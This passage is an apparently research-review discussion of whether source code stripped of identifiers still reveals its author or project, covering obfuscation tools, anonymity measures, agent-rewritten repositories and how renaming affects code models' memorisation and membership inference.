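The figures marked "mixed" are not comparable with the others. For normalisation and imitation, Horlboge and colleagues reasoned that an attacker might not notice the changes, so they trained and tested the classifiers on both the original and the altered version of each program. The Stunnix and Tigress tests used altered code only. Half the programs behind the 53% for normalisation were originals. If the forest still attributed those at its old rate of 69%, it was right about only 38% of the normalised ones, which is better than the "unaware" 20% but far below 53%.

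On the GitHub code, Tigress again reduced an unaware attacker to guessing, but Stunnix lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. Names may have helped less on GitHub to begin with, because contestants probably reuse names from one task to the next, while developers need new ones for a new project. After retraining, both classifiers were more than 30% accurate on Stunnix code, and the forest did slightly better on it than on the undisguised files. Accuracy on Tigress code was at most 8%.

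The retrained Stunnix results come closest to measuring what remains when names, comments and layout are gone, but they depend on which edition of the tool was used. The free edition does not scramble names properly, and Horlboge and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers used it, which would have inflated their accuracy on obfuscated code. Horlboge and colleagues wrote their own scrambler using MD5, a standard function that always turns the same name into the same code unless something random is added. They used a new random seed for each run and describe the names as randomised. But if one run covered many files, a name could have had the same code in all of them, and a classifier could have learned the codes as if they were names.

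Scrambling names reduced accuracy even less in a much larger experiment on machine-written code. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, had 20 language models write 2,500 programs each. They shortened the names with a tool called Terser and trained classifiers on the result to identify which model wrote each program. Their own classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% with all 20 models as candidates, and from 96% to 90% with five closely related OpenAI models.

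This result probably overstates the classifier's ability. Each model solved every task ten times, and if some of those solutions were in the training set and others in the test set, a classifier could succeed by recognising a repeated answer. When Tihanyi and colleagues tested a classifier on 500 programs for new tasks, accuracy fell by only one or two points, but those programs had their original names. Terser also keeps the names of object properties by default, so some original names probably survived.

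### Measuring how well an author is hidden

Accuracy measures only whether the classifier's top candidate is the true author. It doesn't fully measure the risk to a developer in hiding, because a government can also investigate the second candidate. Suppose a classifier gives four candidates confidence scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first is the true author. The classifier wrongly picks the second, but the true author is still one of two obvious suspects.

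Horlboge and colleagues borrowed a stricter standard, k-anonymity, from research on medical and other personal records. A program is k-anonymous under an attribution method if the method assigns exactly the same confidence to the true author and at least k − 1 other candidates, and no single candidate ranks highest. For example, a program is 4-anonymous if there are four candidates and the method assigns each a confidence of 0.25.

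Exact ties are rare in practice, so they also defined an uncertainty score, which measures how close to a tie the true author is:

u(t, c) = 1 − (max N − min N)

Here c is the list of confidences, t is the true author, and N contains the k confidences closest to the true author's, including the author's own. A score of 1 means a perfect tie, and a score near 0 means the author stands out completely.

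Their example is c = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0) with k = 3. If the first candidate wrote the program, the three closest confidences are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. They span 0.7, so the score is 0.3. If the second candidate wrote it, the closest confidences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0, which span 0.1, and the score is 0.9. The same classifier output therefore exposes the first candidate but leaves the second hard to tell apart from two others.

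As a rule of thumb, Horlboge and colleagues count an author as protected when the spread is no larger than the confidence of a random guess, which is 1/n for n candidates. That requires a score of about 0.97 with 30 candidates and 0.99 with 81. They set k to 5 throughout. On contest code, Tigress met the standard against unaware attackers, scoring 0.98 for the forest and 0.97 for the network. Retraining the classifiers reduced these scores to 0.91 and 0.87. On GitHub code, authors remained protected against the retrained forest but not against the retrained network.

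The score is useful for comparing disguises under one classifier, but it is misleading when used to compare classifiers. On undisguised contest code, the forest scored 0.84 and the network 0.26, although the network was only slightly more accurate. A forest spreads its votes over many candidates even when it is right, while the network tends to strongly favour one. Averages also hide differences between authors. With the retrained network, some contestants had scores near 1 and others near 0, so almost none had a score close to the average.

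### Why no tool can anonymise every program

A developer usually doesn't know which attribution method an attacker will use. Horlboge and colleagues therefore define universal k-anonymity, which requires a program to be k-anonymous under every possible method. They prove that no algorithm can achieve it for all programs. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that such a tool exists. It rewrites any program without changing what the program does, and its output is universally k-anonymous.
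2. Anna and Ben have each written a program, and the two programs behave identically. Suppose that the tool's versions of them still differ somewhere.
3. Then there is an attribution method that checks for that difference and answers "Anna" if it finds it and "Ben" if it doesn't. This method tells the two authors apart, so the output was not anonymous after all. The tool must therefore turn both programs into exactly the same text.
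4. If Anna's and Ben's programs behave differently, the tool's versions do too, because the tool preserves behaviour. They cannot be the same text.
5. The tool's outputs are therefore identical exactly when the original programs behave identically. Anyone who had the tool could run it on two programs, compare the results, and learn whether the programs are equivalent.
6. No algorithm can decide that for every pair of programs, which is an established result in the theory of computation. So the tool cannot exist.

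The definition is stricter than this argument needs. An attribution method that always chooses Anna in a tie is right half the time when there are two equally likely candidates, which is all that Horlboge and colleagues require of a method. Under a literal reading of the definition, no program could be universally k-anonymous, regardless of what is computable. The proof works better when applied to the weaker requirement that nothing in the output should depend on which of two people wrote an equivalent program. No algorithm can meet even that requirement in every case.

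The theorem does not show that any particular recogniser will succeed. Step 3 constructs its attribution method from the two outputs, with the correct answers already known, whereas a real classifier has to learn from Anna's other programs. The difference between the outputs might be a semicolon unrelated to her habits, which would satisfy the proof even if no person, random forest or language model could use it.

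The theorem rules out only a single procedure that would anonymise every program anyone might write. It may still be possible to anonymise a particular program. If thirty contestants have written programs that behave identically, for example, an organiser can replace all of them with one reference solution, and no method can then tell the authors apart. The theorem therefore provides very little support for Claim 1, that stripped code can still single out its project. The retrained classifiers are much better evidence that usable information survives, although that evidence is about authors rather than projects.

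### The clues that survived

To find out what the retrained classifiers were using, Horlboge and colleagues traced the classifiers' decisions back to the code. For lightly altered programs, they coloured each region by how much it contributed to the attribution. Code obfuscated with Tigress is unreadable, so colouring it would not have helped. Instead, they deleted each piece of the original program in turn, obfuscated the rest, and measured how much the classifier's confidence in the true author changed.

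Four kinds of clue kept recurring in the contest code:

- **Text strings.** Stunnix writes them in a numerical notation, but the same string always looks the same. Tigress hides the characters but left an empty function behind for each string, and the code that rebuilds a string is longer for a longer string.
- **Include directives.** These lines at the top of a C file name the libraries that it uses, and Stunnix doesn't touch them. Tigress replaces each line with the full contents of the library's header file, which is just as informative to a classifier.
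- **Calls to library functions.** Normalisation and Stunnix leave them as they are, and imitation changes only a few. Tigress removes the function's name from the call but keeps the number and types of its arguments.
- **The organisation of the program.** Every disguise except Tigress largely preserves it.

When Tigress disguised library calls, it kept argument names copied from the header files, and these names identified some of the functions. For example, `abs`, which makes a number positive, and `close`, which closes a file, both take one integer and return one, so their disguised calls would otherwise look alike. Because the argument is named `__x` for `abs` and `filedes` for `close`, a classifier could tell the two apart without seeing either function's name.

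A language's own vocabulary and its libraries reveal a good deal even when no name chosen by the programmer is left. The amount of this evidence in a stripped sample depends on the sample's length. The stripped version of Django's `authenticate` function has no text strings or imports, and its only recognisable library call is to Python's `get`, so the main remaining clue is its structure. A whole file would usually contain all these kinds of clues.

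Horlboge and colleagues then tried to remove the clues that Tigress had left. After each change, they checked what the classifiers still relied on before adding another. They deleted the empty functions, padded short strings to a minimum length, included every standard C header in every program, added at least one call to each library function that occurred anywhere in the collection, and removed everything but the necessary types from the disguised calls. Several of these changes give every program the same feature, so that a call to `abs`, for example, no longer distinguishes one programmer from another.

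After all the changes and another round of retraining, the forest attributed 17 of the 240 contest programs correctly (7%) and the network 14 (6%), while guessing would get eight. The uncertainty score reached 0.97 for the forest, which meets the rule of thumb for protection, and 0.94 for the network. Horlboge and colleagues report only this combined result, so readers cannot tell whether strings, libraries or structure mattered most.

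The researchers warn against reading the result as a general solution, because they could inspect the classifiers they were trying to defeat, which a developer in hiding cannot do. They did not repeat the experiment on the GitHub code. Tigress also makes programs unreadable by design, so an evaluator could hardly use its output to test whether a model can repair ordinary code.

Language models might offer an easier way to change a program's style while keeping it readable. Horlboge and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite the contest programs in a different style, but 11% of the results were not valid C, and another 37% crashed or behaved differently from the originals. They left further work on the idea to others, and *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026) later compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on this kind of rewriting. Both models are far behind current ones, so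 the failure rate in the first trial is weak evidence of how well a model could disguise an author today.

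## From author to project: shared style, shared purpose and shared origin

The retrained classifiers of Horlboge and colleagues could often identify the author of code with scrambled names. In a recognition test, the model must identify the project instead. Many people have edited Django, and some of them have also written code for other projects. An analyst who knew who wrote a stripped function might therefore still not know which project it came from.

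### What a project blurs and what it adds

Large projects reduce differences in personal coding style. A formatter rewrites the layout, a style guide sets rules for many small choices, and reviewers ask for changes until new code resembles the old. Dipongkor and colleagues cite style guides and automatic style checkers as one reason contributors to large systems are hard to tell apart.

Some personal habits still survive. Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, trained a language model on two decades of changes to the Linux kernel. They tested whether it could detect when two changes had the same author, using 672 people whose work was not in the training data. From the code alone, the model reached an AUC of 0.907. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1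 is perfect. However, the code kept its identifiers, and kernel developers often return to the same part of the system, so the model may have partly matched topics rather than habits.

For someone trying to name a project, personal habits are an unreliable clue, because people take them along to their next project. Projects also have features of their own, and some of these survive identifier removal:

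- **Idioms.** In Django, a class that represents a database table carries its own "not found" error, and lookups go through a manager object attached to the class. The stripped `authenticate` function still shows this pattern, as `C1.E1` and `C1.k2`.
- **Error messages.** An unusual message can identify a project almost as well as its name.
- **Helper patterns.** A small function that the whole project calls remains conspicuous under a placeholder name.
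- **Dependencies.** A project's particular mix of outside libraries can set it apart.
- **Directory structure.** The names of files and folders disappear, but their number, nesting and sizes do not.

However, websites built with Django handle failed lookups the same way `authenticate` does, so the pattern doesn't distinguish Django's own repository from other code that uses Django.

Names may also supply much of the information that models use when they have the choice. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models*, trained CodeBERT, a small language model for code, to guess the types of variables and to detect security flaws. They looked for words that were both informative about the answer and peculiar to a few projects, using this score:

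score(w, l) = p(l | w) × log(N / n(w))

Here w is a word and l is a possible answer, such as "contains a flaw". The first factor is the share of the word's occurrences that go with that answer. N is the number of projects and n(w) is the number that contain the word, so a word found in every project scores zero. Most of the high-scoring words were names chosen by programmers. In 69% of the security examples, the word that most influenced CodeBERT's answer was a high-scoring word. For variable types, the figure was only 13%, but it was 62% for the second most influential word.

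CodeBERT did much worse on projects it had not been trained on, where those names were missing or meant something else. Neither task involved identifying a project, and a model that relies mainly on names may still be able to use other clues, as Horlboge and colleagues' forest did after retraining.

### Moving the test code away from the training code

In *Authorship Attribution of Source Code* (2020), Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues measured how much attribution depends on a programmer's surroundings. They built a random forest and a neural network that learn from the words in a program and from paths through its syntax tree. On files from 40 open-source Java projects, the forest was 98.5% accurate and the network 97.9%.

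Each of those projects had a single author, who had no other project in the collection. The classifiers could therefore have succeeded by recognising the project, and the accuracy figures cannot show whether they did. The package name, which usually appears at the top of a Java file, might have been enough to identify the project.

Bogomolov and colleagues use "work context" to mean a programmer's surroundings, including neighbouring code, the project's subject, its conventions and shared utilities, the company's style guide and the programming tools. To separate work context from personal habit, they collected methods written by roughly two dozen of the most active contributors to IntelliJ IDEA, a large programming tool with about 500 contributors.

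They then varied how far apart the training and test code were in the folder tree. At the greatest distance, all of an author's methods from any one top-level folder went either to training or to testing. At the smallest distance, training and test methods could come from neighbouring folders nine levels down. The authors and the methods stayed the same, and the amount of training data hardly changed.

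| Classifier | Smallest distance | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 48% | 22% |
| Random forest | 42.2% | 19.6% |

Both classifiers lost more than half their accuracy but still did much better than guessing. The experiment measures distance within one project. Bogomolov and colleagues would have preferred to train and test on different projects, but they had no way to measure how similar two projects' work contexts were. Preliminary tests within two other large Java projects, Gradle and Mule, showed the same pattern.

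Bogomolov and colleagues also tested how accuracy changed over time. They sorted each author's methods by date, divided them into ten equal parts, trained on one part and tested on later ones. Accuracy fell by more than a factor of three for the most distant parts. Programmers' habits may have changed over the years, but IntelliJ IDEA changed too, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

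These results suggest that code contains a lot of information about its work context. They do not show how much of that information would remain after the identifiers are renamed, since the classifiers were given all the original names.

Savenkov (2026) treats recognition of this kind as a privacy risk. *CIDR* presents a dataset of 4,687 private repositories that companies contributed for research, with about a billion lines of code in 84 programming languages. An automatic tool removes people's names, company names, passwords and internal addresses. In code files it edits only comments and text strings, leaving identifiers and structure unchanged.

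Savenkov warns that an informed reader might still connect a repository with a company through its coding style, naming habits, specialised abstractions or non-English comments. No automatic step prevents this, so CIDR relies on contracts that restrict how people use the data. The tool also gives each person a consistent pseudonym, so an analyst could pool everything that person wrote, as Dauber and colleagues did. Savenkov calls the risk theoretical and reports no attempt to measure it. Even a successful attempt would be weak evidence about stripped code, because the code in CIDR keeps its identifiers.

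### Three reasons why code looks alike

A stripped file may closely resemble one from Django because the same people or conventions shaped both, because both do the same job, or because one derives from the other. A similarity score can be high in all three cases, but only derivation would mean that the file came from Django.

Apache Commons is a family of small Java libraries, developed under one foundation, for jobs such as reading CSV files and parsing command-line options. Because the libraries share conventions, code stripped of its identifiers might be clearly recognisable as Apache Commons code without being traceable to a particular library.

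Shared purpose can be just as misleading. Django and Flask are independent Python web frameworks, but both must match a web address to a function, read the request and send a response, and some of these steps have an obvious order. Similarly, login code in an unrelated project might look up a user, stop if there isn't one, and then check the password. Without its names, it would look a lot like `authenticate`. Even the extra password hash, which looks pointless, could recur, because other programmers also need to hide the difference in timing.

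Derivation causes a different problem because a file can then have more than one correct source. The video downloader yt-dlp, for example, is a fork of youtube-dl, a copy that other developers continued separately. If neither project has changed a file since the split, its contents cannot show which project an evaluator took it from.

A vendored copy is a library's source code kept inside another project's repository. For example, Python's package installer, pip, contains a vendored copy of Requests, a library for fetching web pages. If an evaluator takes a file from that copy and expects the answer "pip", a model that answers "Requests" is marked wrong even though it recognised the code.

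Copied code is common enough to affect a test. Bogomolov and colleagues cite a survey of GitHub in which 6% of Java projects were complete clones of other projects and 14% contained more than 50% cloned code. Removing near-duplicates from training data, as Hugging Face did, can also mean that a model has seen a shared file under only one project's name. Evaluators should therefore search for copies of their samples before deciding which answers to accept.

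Research on copied code uses a scale that helps to place identifier removal. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, describe four types of clone:

| Type | How the copy differs from the original |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only in white space, comments and layout |
| 2 | In names, types or fixed values, with the same syntax |
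| 3 | In some statements, which someone has added, deleted or changed |
| 4 | In the whole implementation, though it does the same job |

A stripped file is a Type 2 clone of the original. Gurioli and colleagues searched only for the sources of Type 1 and Type 2 clones, because a more heavily changed fragment might come from one source or be a generalisation from many.

One study took fragments from an earlier version of The Stack and searched for their sources among 100,000 snippets. To imitate renaming, it replaced some words with random strings. Each word longer than three characters that occurred more than twice in the fragment had a 20% chance of being replaced. The study's system uses a language model to find 100 likely sources, then ranks them by comparing short runs of characters. It performed about as well as an established plagiarism detector on fragments of 30 tokens, and up to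 5.4% better on fragments of 60 tokens or more. But most names remain after this renaming, so the result is little evidence of how well the system would find a source when every name is gone.

### Rewriting a repository without seeing it

Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Launder-Bench*, tested much heavier changes. They wanted to know whether a detector can trace a repository to its source after a coding agent has rebuilt it from a description. They started with 282 public repositories, 199 in Python and 83 in Java, including Django and Flask. The rewriting went roughly as follows:

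1. An agent read the repository and described its behaviour as a set of modules, leaving out the project's name, file names and folder layout.
2. The researchers hid the source code.
3. Fresh sessions of the agent wrote each module from its description and from the interfaces of the modules it depended on.
4. The agent assembled the modules and repaired the program until it passed tests based on the original's recorded outputs.
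5. For some rewrites, the agent also received a list of names that had survived from the source, and removed those that the behaviour did not require.

The agent was OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6-Sol. Hu and colleagues accepted a rewrite if it reproduced at least half of the expected outputs exactly, and 62% of the rewrites reproduced all of them. Some rewrites were in the original language and others were in JavaScript. The median rewrite was about 1% of the size of its source, presumably because it only had to reproduce the tested behaviour.

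One task contains 1,128 pairs of a rewrite and its source, and comparison pairs that match the rewrites with other repositories in the same field. A detector should score the true pairs higher. The other task has 229 queries. In each, the detector has to pick a rewrite's source from 20 candidate repositories: the true source, five repositories from the same field and 14 others.

The repositories from the same field show how similar code can become through shared purpose alone. For jwcrypto, a Python library that signs and encrypts web tokens, these repositories include PyJWT and joserfc, which do much the same job. Hu and colleagues screened out likely copies by requiring low similarity, but they do not guarantee that the rest are independent.

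### The reference band

A detector asked to choose among 20 candidates always has a favourite, even if none of the candidates is the source. Hu and colleagues therefore added a minimum level of evidence, the reference band. For a source s and a detector that gives similarity scores d, it is:

β(s) = max d(s, n), over all n in N(s)

N(s) is the set of comparison repositories from the same field as s. The band is thus the highest score that the detector gives to the source paired with any of them. A rewrite r passes only if:

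d(r, s) > β(s)

The rewrite must resemble the source more closely than any comparison repository does. For full credit on a query, the detector must also rank the true source first among the 20 candidates.

The Python rewrite of jwcrypto fails this test. UniXcoder, a language model that turns code into numbers so that similar code gets similar numbers, gives the rewrite a score of 0.814 against its source, while its highest score for jwcrypto and a comparison library is 0.948. With CodeBERT the two scores are 0.9956 and 0.9958, so the rewrite falls short by only 0.0002. Both models give the rewrite a high similarity score, but no higher than they give pairs of libraries that are presumably unrelated.

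The table shows the results for five detectors that could process the whole benchmark. All are static, meaning they examine code without running it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and rank the true source first 5% of the time.

| Detector | AUC on pairs | True source ranked first | Ranked first and above the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.661 | 22% | 1% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.591 | 9% | 2% |
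| CodeBERT | 0.583 | 6% | 1% |
| Weighted word counts | 0.493 | 5% | 0% |
| Shared vocabulary | 0.288 | 0% | 0% |

The shared-vocabulary detector's very low AUC means that it usually scored comparison repositories above the true source. Size may be part of the reason, since a tiny program can contain only a small fraction of the words in a huge one.

UniXcoder did best when both the source and the rewrite were in Java, with an AUC of 0.834. Even then, only 9% of the rewrites passed the band. GraphCodeBERT passed 50% of these Java rewrites, but also 24% of the comparison pairs, so passing its band was weak evidence of derivation.

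The 1% figure may understate how much evidence of the source remained. The 22% comes from ranking, which compares one rewrite with 20 candidates, whereas the 1% depends on a band set by comparing the source with other complete repositories, most of them presumably written by people. A rewrite could fall below the band just because it is small, machine-written or in a different programming language. With UniXcoder, for example, no rewrites from Python to JavaScript passed, though the model ranked the true source first for a quarter of them.

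The band also depends heavily on which repositories Hu and colleagues chose for comparison, because a single close match can set it. They tested this with a simple detector that counts types of syntax-tree nodes. When they removed each source's closest comparison repository, correctly passed rewrites rose from 46 to 71 out of 417, but wrongly passed comparison pairs also rose from 255 to 354 out of 2,037. The screening could instead have made the band too low if it removed independent projects that happened to look very similar to the source.

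The ranking result, on the other hand, makes the detectors look more capable than they are. When Hu and colleagues drew the competing repositories at random, UniXcoder ranked the true source first 84% of the time with two candidates, 42% with 20, and 7% with the full pool of 1,382. The main test's figure for 20 candidates is lower, at 22%, probably because that test always includes repositories from the same field. Public code hosts have millions of repositories, and a recognition test that asks a model for a project's name gives it no shortlist.

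Hu and colleagues also removed the true source from 20 queries and set a score below which the detector should return no match. CodeBERT still returned a wrong repository in five cases and UniXcoder in two. A recognition test needs a similar control to show how often a model names a project when it should have no basis for an answer.

### How far rewriting differs from renaming

The rewrites in Launder-Bench changed far more than names. Hu and colleagues measured the overlap between sources and rewrites on scales where 1 means identical. The table compares their medians with the values that removing only the identifiers would normally produce.

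| Feature | After identifier removal | Median overlap in Launder-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Names chosen by the programmer | Gone | 0.008 |
| Text strings | Unchanged, unless removed separately | 0.005 |
| Imports and function calls | Outside libraries unchanged | 0.003 |
| Patterns in the syntax tree | Unchanged | 0.141 |

These rewrites remove the strings, the libraries and most of the structure as well as the names, so a detector's failure on them is poor evidence that a project becomes unrecognisable when only the names change. Success would have been more informative, because clues that survive a complete rewrite would probably survive renaming too.

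Even with the source files hidden, GPT-5.6-Sol could have reproduced parts of famous repositories such as Django from memory, because it had probably been trained on them. That would tend to make the rewrites easier to trace, so it cannot explain why the detectors did so badly.

A smaller experiment with 29 repositories comes closer to testing renaming. Hu and colleagues had an agent read the source and disguise it in place. They compared the results with programs that other agents had written from a short description and test cases, and found that the disguised versions resembled the source more. On the 15 repositories whose disguised version ran, weighted word counts separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1.00), and UniXcoder reached 0.93. But most of the disguised programs that ran failed most tests, and the agents had changed more than names.

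Hu and colleagues also tried mechanical edits on 20 of the finished rewrites. Splitting identifiers, merging them and renaming text strings each broke all 20 programs. Deleting comments broke none and barely changed the similarity scores for words and short runs of characters. Because they edited the rewrites rather than the original repositories, the experiment does not measure how well a detector could match a repository with a copy that differs only in its names.

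## Names as keys to what a code model has memorised

Even if stripped code still contains evidence of its project, Claim 2 holds only if a model can use that evidence to retrieve what it memorised. A dictionary is ordered by spelling, so a reader who has only a word's meaning will struggle to find the word, even though the dictionary contains both. A code model may depend on names in a similar way.

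### How renaming interrupts recall

A language model writes code one token at a time. At each step it takes the tokens so far and gives every possible next token a probability. If the model trains on Django's login code often enough, the tokens that come next in that file become very probable whenever the tokens before them appear. Take this line from `authenticate`:

```python
user = UserModel._default_manager.get_by_natural_key(username)
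```

A model that has memorised the file will give a high probability to `get` after `UserModel._default_manager.`, then to `_by`, and so on to the end of the name. Each correct token becomes part of the cue for the next one. In the stripped version, the line reads `v1 = C1.k2.f2(a2)`. The cue is now `C1.k2.`, which the model never learned to associate with this file. The correct continuation is now `f2`, so a model that still recalled `get_by_natural_key` would predict the wrong text.

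The longest stretch of the stripped function without a replaced name runs from `is None:` through `return` to `try:`. Many Python functions contain those words in that order. The function keeps its unusual features, such as creating an object and throwing it away, but these are part of its structure rather than a familiar run of text.

Models do represent such facts internally. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity shows what role a variable plays, such as stepping through a sequence. Giving the variable a neutral name lowered the test's AUC by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to about 0.88. This was a mild change, because the other names and the comments stayed in place. A model could also have the general skill of recognising variables' roles without connecting a particular arrangement of roles with Django.

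Under the retrieval-key hypothesis, a model uses familiar names to retrieve much of what it has memorised. After renaming, the model still contains the memorised material but may be unable to retrieve it unless it first works out the original names. If the hypothesis is right, renaming should reduce a model's performance more on code it has memorised than on code it has never seen.

### Four ways to obscure a name

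The phrase "retrieval cues" comes from Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*. They replaced the names in Python programs in four ways, without changing what the programs did:

- **Placeholders**, such as `class1` and `var1`.
- **Look-alikes**, made of characters that are hard to tell apart.
- **Terms from another field**, such as `adrenaline_fd`.
- **Misleading names**, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up.

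The programs came from ClassEval, a collection of Python classes with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The median variable name was about eight characters long in ClassEval and about two in the contest solutions.

In the first task, four models summarised the code and GPT-4o graded the summaries out of 100. For whole ClassEval classes, GPT-4o's own score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 after renaming, and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o correctly described one class as a Minesweeper game, but after renaming, it only listed line by line what happened to a grid. On the contest code, no model lost more than six points. The purpose of such a program is usually clear from its algorithm, and the original names gave little information about it.

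In the second task, the models predicted a program's output for a given input. Names should not matter here, since they don't affect the output. Le and colleagues used only the more complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and ran each five times. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Another field | Misleading |
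|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Most of the ClassEval scores fell too, though Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better with placeholders than with the original names. There were only 37 programs, so each one accounts for 2.7 points.

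To test whether the models were recalling memorised answers, Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs that changed their outputs, then counted how often a model still gave the old output from the public dataset. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so for 13 programs with the original names, 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. Le and colleagues conclude that names act as keys to memorised pairs of code and output.

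This is the study's most direct evidence for the hypothesis, but the numbers are small, and some recall remained after the renaming. A model can also produce an old output through an ordinary mistake if the new input is close to the old one.

Lost recall doesn't explain the fall in accuracy either. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench, yet its accuracy fell 7.5 points with look-alike names. GPT-4o gave the fewest old outputs with misleading names, but its accuracy barely changed with them. All four schemes remove the original names, so if those names only helped models recall memorised code, all four should reduce accuracy by about the same amount. But on the contest code, look-alike names reduced every model's accuracy the most, probably because they make it hard to keep track of which variable is which.

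### Names also tell the reader what code is for

The loss of useful information, rather than memorisation, could explain why a model does worse on renamed code. Programmers choose names to tell readers what the code does, so without them a model has less to go on, just as a person would. On this view, renaming makes every task harder, including tasks on code the model has never seen.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested how strongly models rely on this kind of meaning. They gave a function the names from an unrelated function and asked models to summarise it, complete it or match it with a description. The answers often moved towards the function that had supplied the names. Changing a variable's name mattered less when a model had to infer the variable's type and the nearby code was enough to determine it.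 Most of the models were several generations old, and Shen and colleagues are tentative about the mechanism, but the results show that names can steer a model towards an answer that cannot have come from the rest of the code.

"Retrieval" can mean recalling either general knowledge or a particular repository. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a model that had to predict the output of a Java program with a method called `binomialCoefficient`. The model used the textbook formula and paid little attention to the loops. The name was a key to general mathematical knowledge, which the model could have learned from thousands of sources. An evaluator looking for a memorised repository needs evidence of knowledge specific to that repository.

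If names help a model retrieve memorised code, changing them should hurt its performance more on old, widely copied code than on new code. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had seven models repair Java bugs before and after the code was rewritten without changing its behaviour, which included replacing names with synonyms. On Defects4J, an old and widely copied collection, success rates fell by between 4% for GPT-4o and 16% for Llama 3.1. The effect was smaller on GitBug-Java, whose bugs date from 2023, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the rewriting also changed control flow and formatting, the two collections may differ in other ways, and the newest models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, may have trained on both.

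### Membership inference after renaming

Researchers can avoid guessing what a model has seen by training it themselves. They can then measure its memory with membership inference, which means deciding from a model's output probabilities whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest score is the loss:

L(x; M) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here x is a text of n tokens, M is the model, and p is the probability that M gives to each token based on the tokens before it. A low loss means that the model predicted the text well, which suggests that it was trained on that text.

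A single strange name can change the score a lot. If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.9, the average loss is 0.11. If one of them is instead a random name with a probability of 0.01, the average loss rises to 1.23. Code can also have a low loss because it is ordinary, so the score is most useful for comparing groups of files.

In *How Do Semantically Equivalent Code Transformations Impact Membership Inference on LLMs*, Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025) asked whether a company could hide its use of restricted code by rewriting the code before training on it. They collected 23 rules for rewriting Java code that are meant to preserve its behaviour. One replaces variable names with random strings, so that `INSTANCE` might become `nggqvDi7ku`. Others turn `for` loops into `while` loops or swap the branches of an `if`. They fine-tuned eight models on original code and on code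 rewritten by each rule, using about 13,000 files.

They then tested every model on the original files, using a detector to separate up to 1,000 files that had been in the training set, in original or rewritten form, from an equal number that had not. The table gives the AUC of the loss score multiplied by 100, so random guessing would score 50.

| Model | Trained on original code | Trained on renamed code | Change |
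|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 96.9 | 88.9 | −8.0 |
| CodeGen (350 million parameters) | 90.8 | 88.2 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) | 95.4 | 85.2 | −10.2 |
| Stable Code (3 billion) | 98.9 | 96.6 | −2.3 |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 98.5 | 93.7 | −4.8 |
| Mellum (4 billion) | 98.5 | 93.6 | −4.9 |
| StarCoder2 (7 billion) | 75.9 | 74.7 | −1.2 |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 91.5 | 90.6 | −0.9 |

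Renaming weakened detection more consistently than any other rule, while the models' accuracy at completing code fell by no more than 1.5 points. Renaming hardly affected detection for the two largest models. Even with two other membership scores, their AUC changed by at most about 1.5 points.

Yang and colleagues conclude that rewriting affects larger models less, but the models also differed in how much training they had. Both 7-billion-parameter models were trained on the data for two passes, and most of the others for three or more. CodeGen, the only small model with two passes, had its AUC fall by only 2.6 points. The larger StarCoder2's AUC had little room to fall, since it was only 76 before any renaming.

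Names were not the only cue, since replacing constants with equivalent arithmetic lowered the AUC by 7.2 points on DeepSeek-Coder. Applying all the rules together hid the training files less well than renaming alone on five of the eight models, including DeepSeek-Coder, where the AUC fell by only 2.8 points. It hid them better on the other three, including both 7-billion-parameter models. It is hard to see why extra changes to renamed code would make the original easier to detect, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

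Yang and colleagues renamed the training code and tested the models on the original. In a recognition test, the model has trained on the original and the evaluator shows it the renamed version. This difference is the more important problem for interpreting such a test. The two directions may give different results because a model can often guess original names from context, but not random ones.

The models had just been fine-tuned on a small set of files, whereas a repository in a commercial model's training data is mixed in with trillions of other tokens. The rule also renamed only variables, so method names, class names, comments and text strings could still identify a file. An AUC of 85 or more on most models therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise a memorised file from its structure alone.

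### Training on the original, testing on the renamed copy

*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment similar to a recognition test. The experiment uses TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how a system may behave so that a program can check the design for errors. In each task, a model must turn an English description into a formal version, called a specification.

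They split 111 tasks into two halves and fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, one on each half. Every task was then familiar to one copy and new to the other. They tested both copies on the original tasks and on versions with random names, and calculated a difference in differences:

DiD = average of [(c − r) for the copy that saw the task − (c − r) for the copy that did not]

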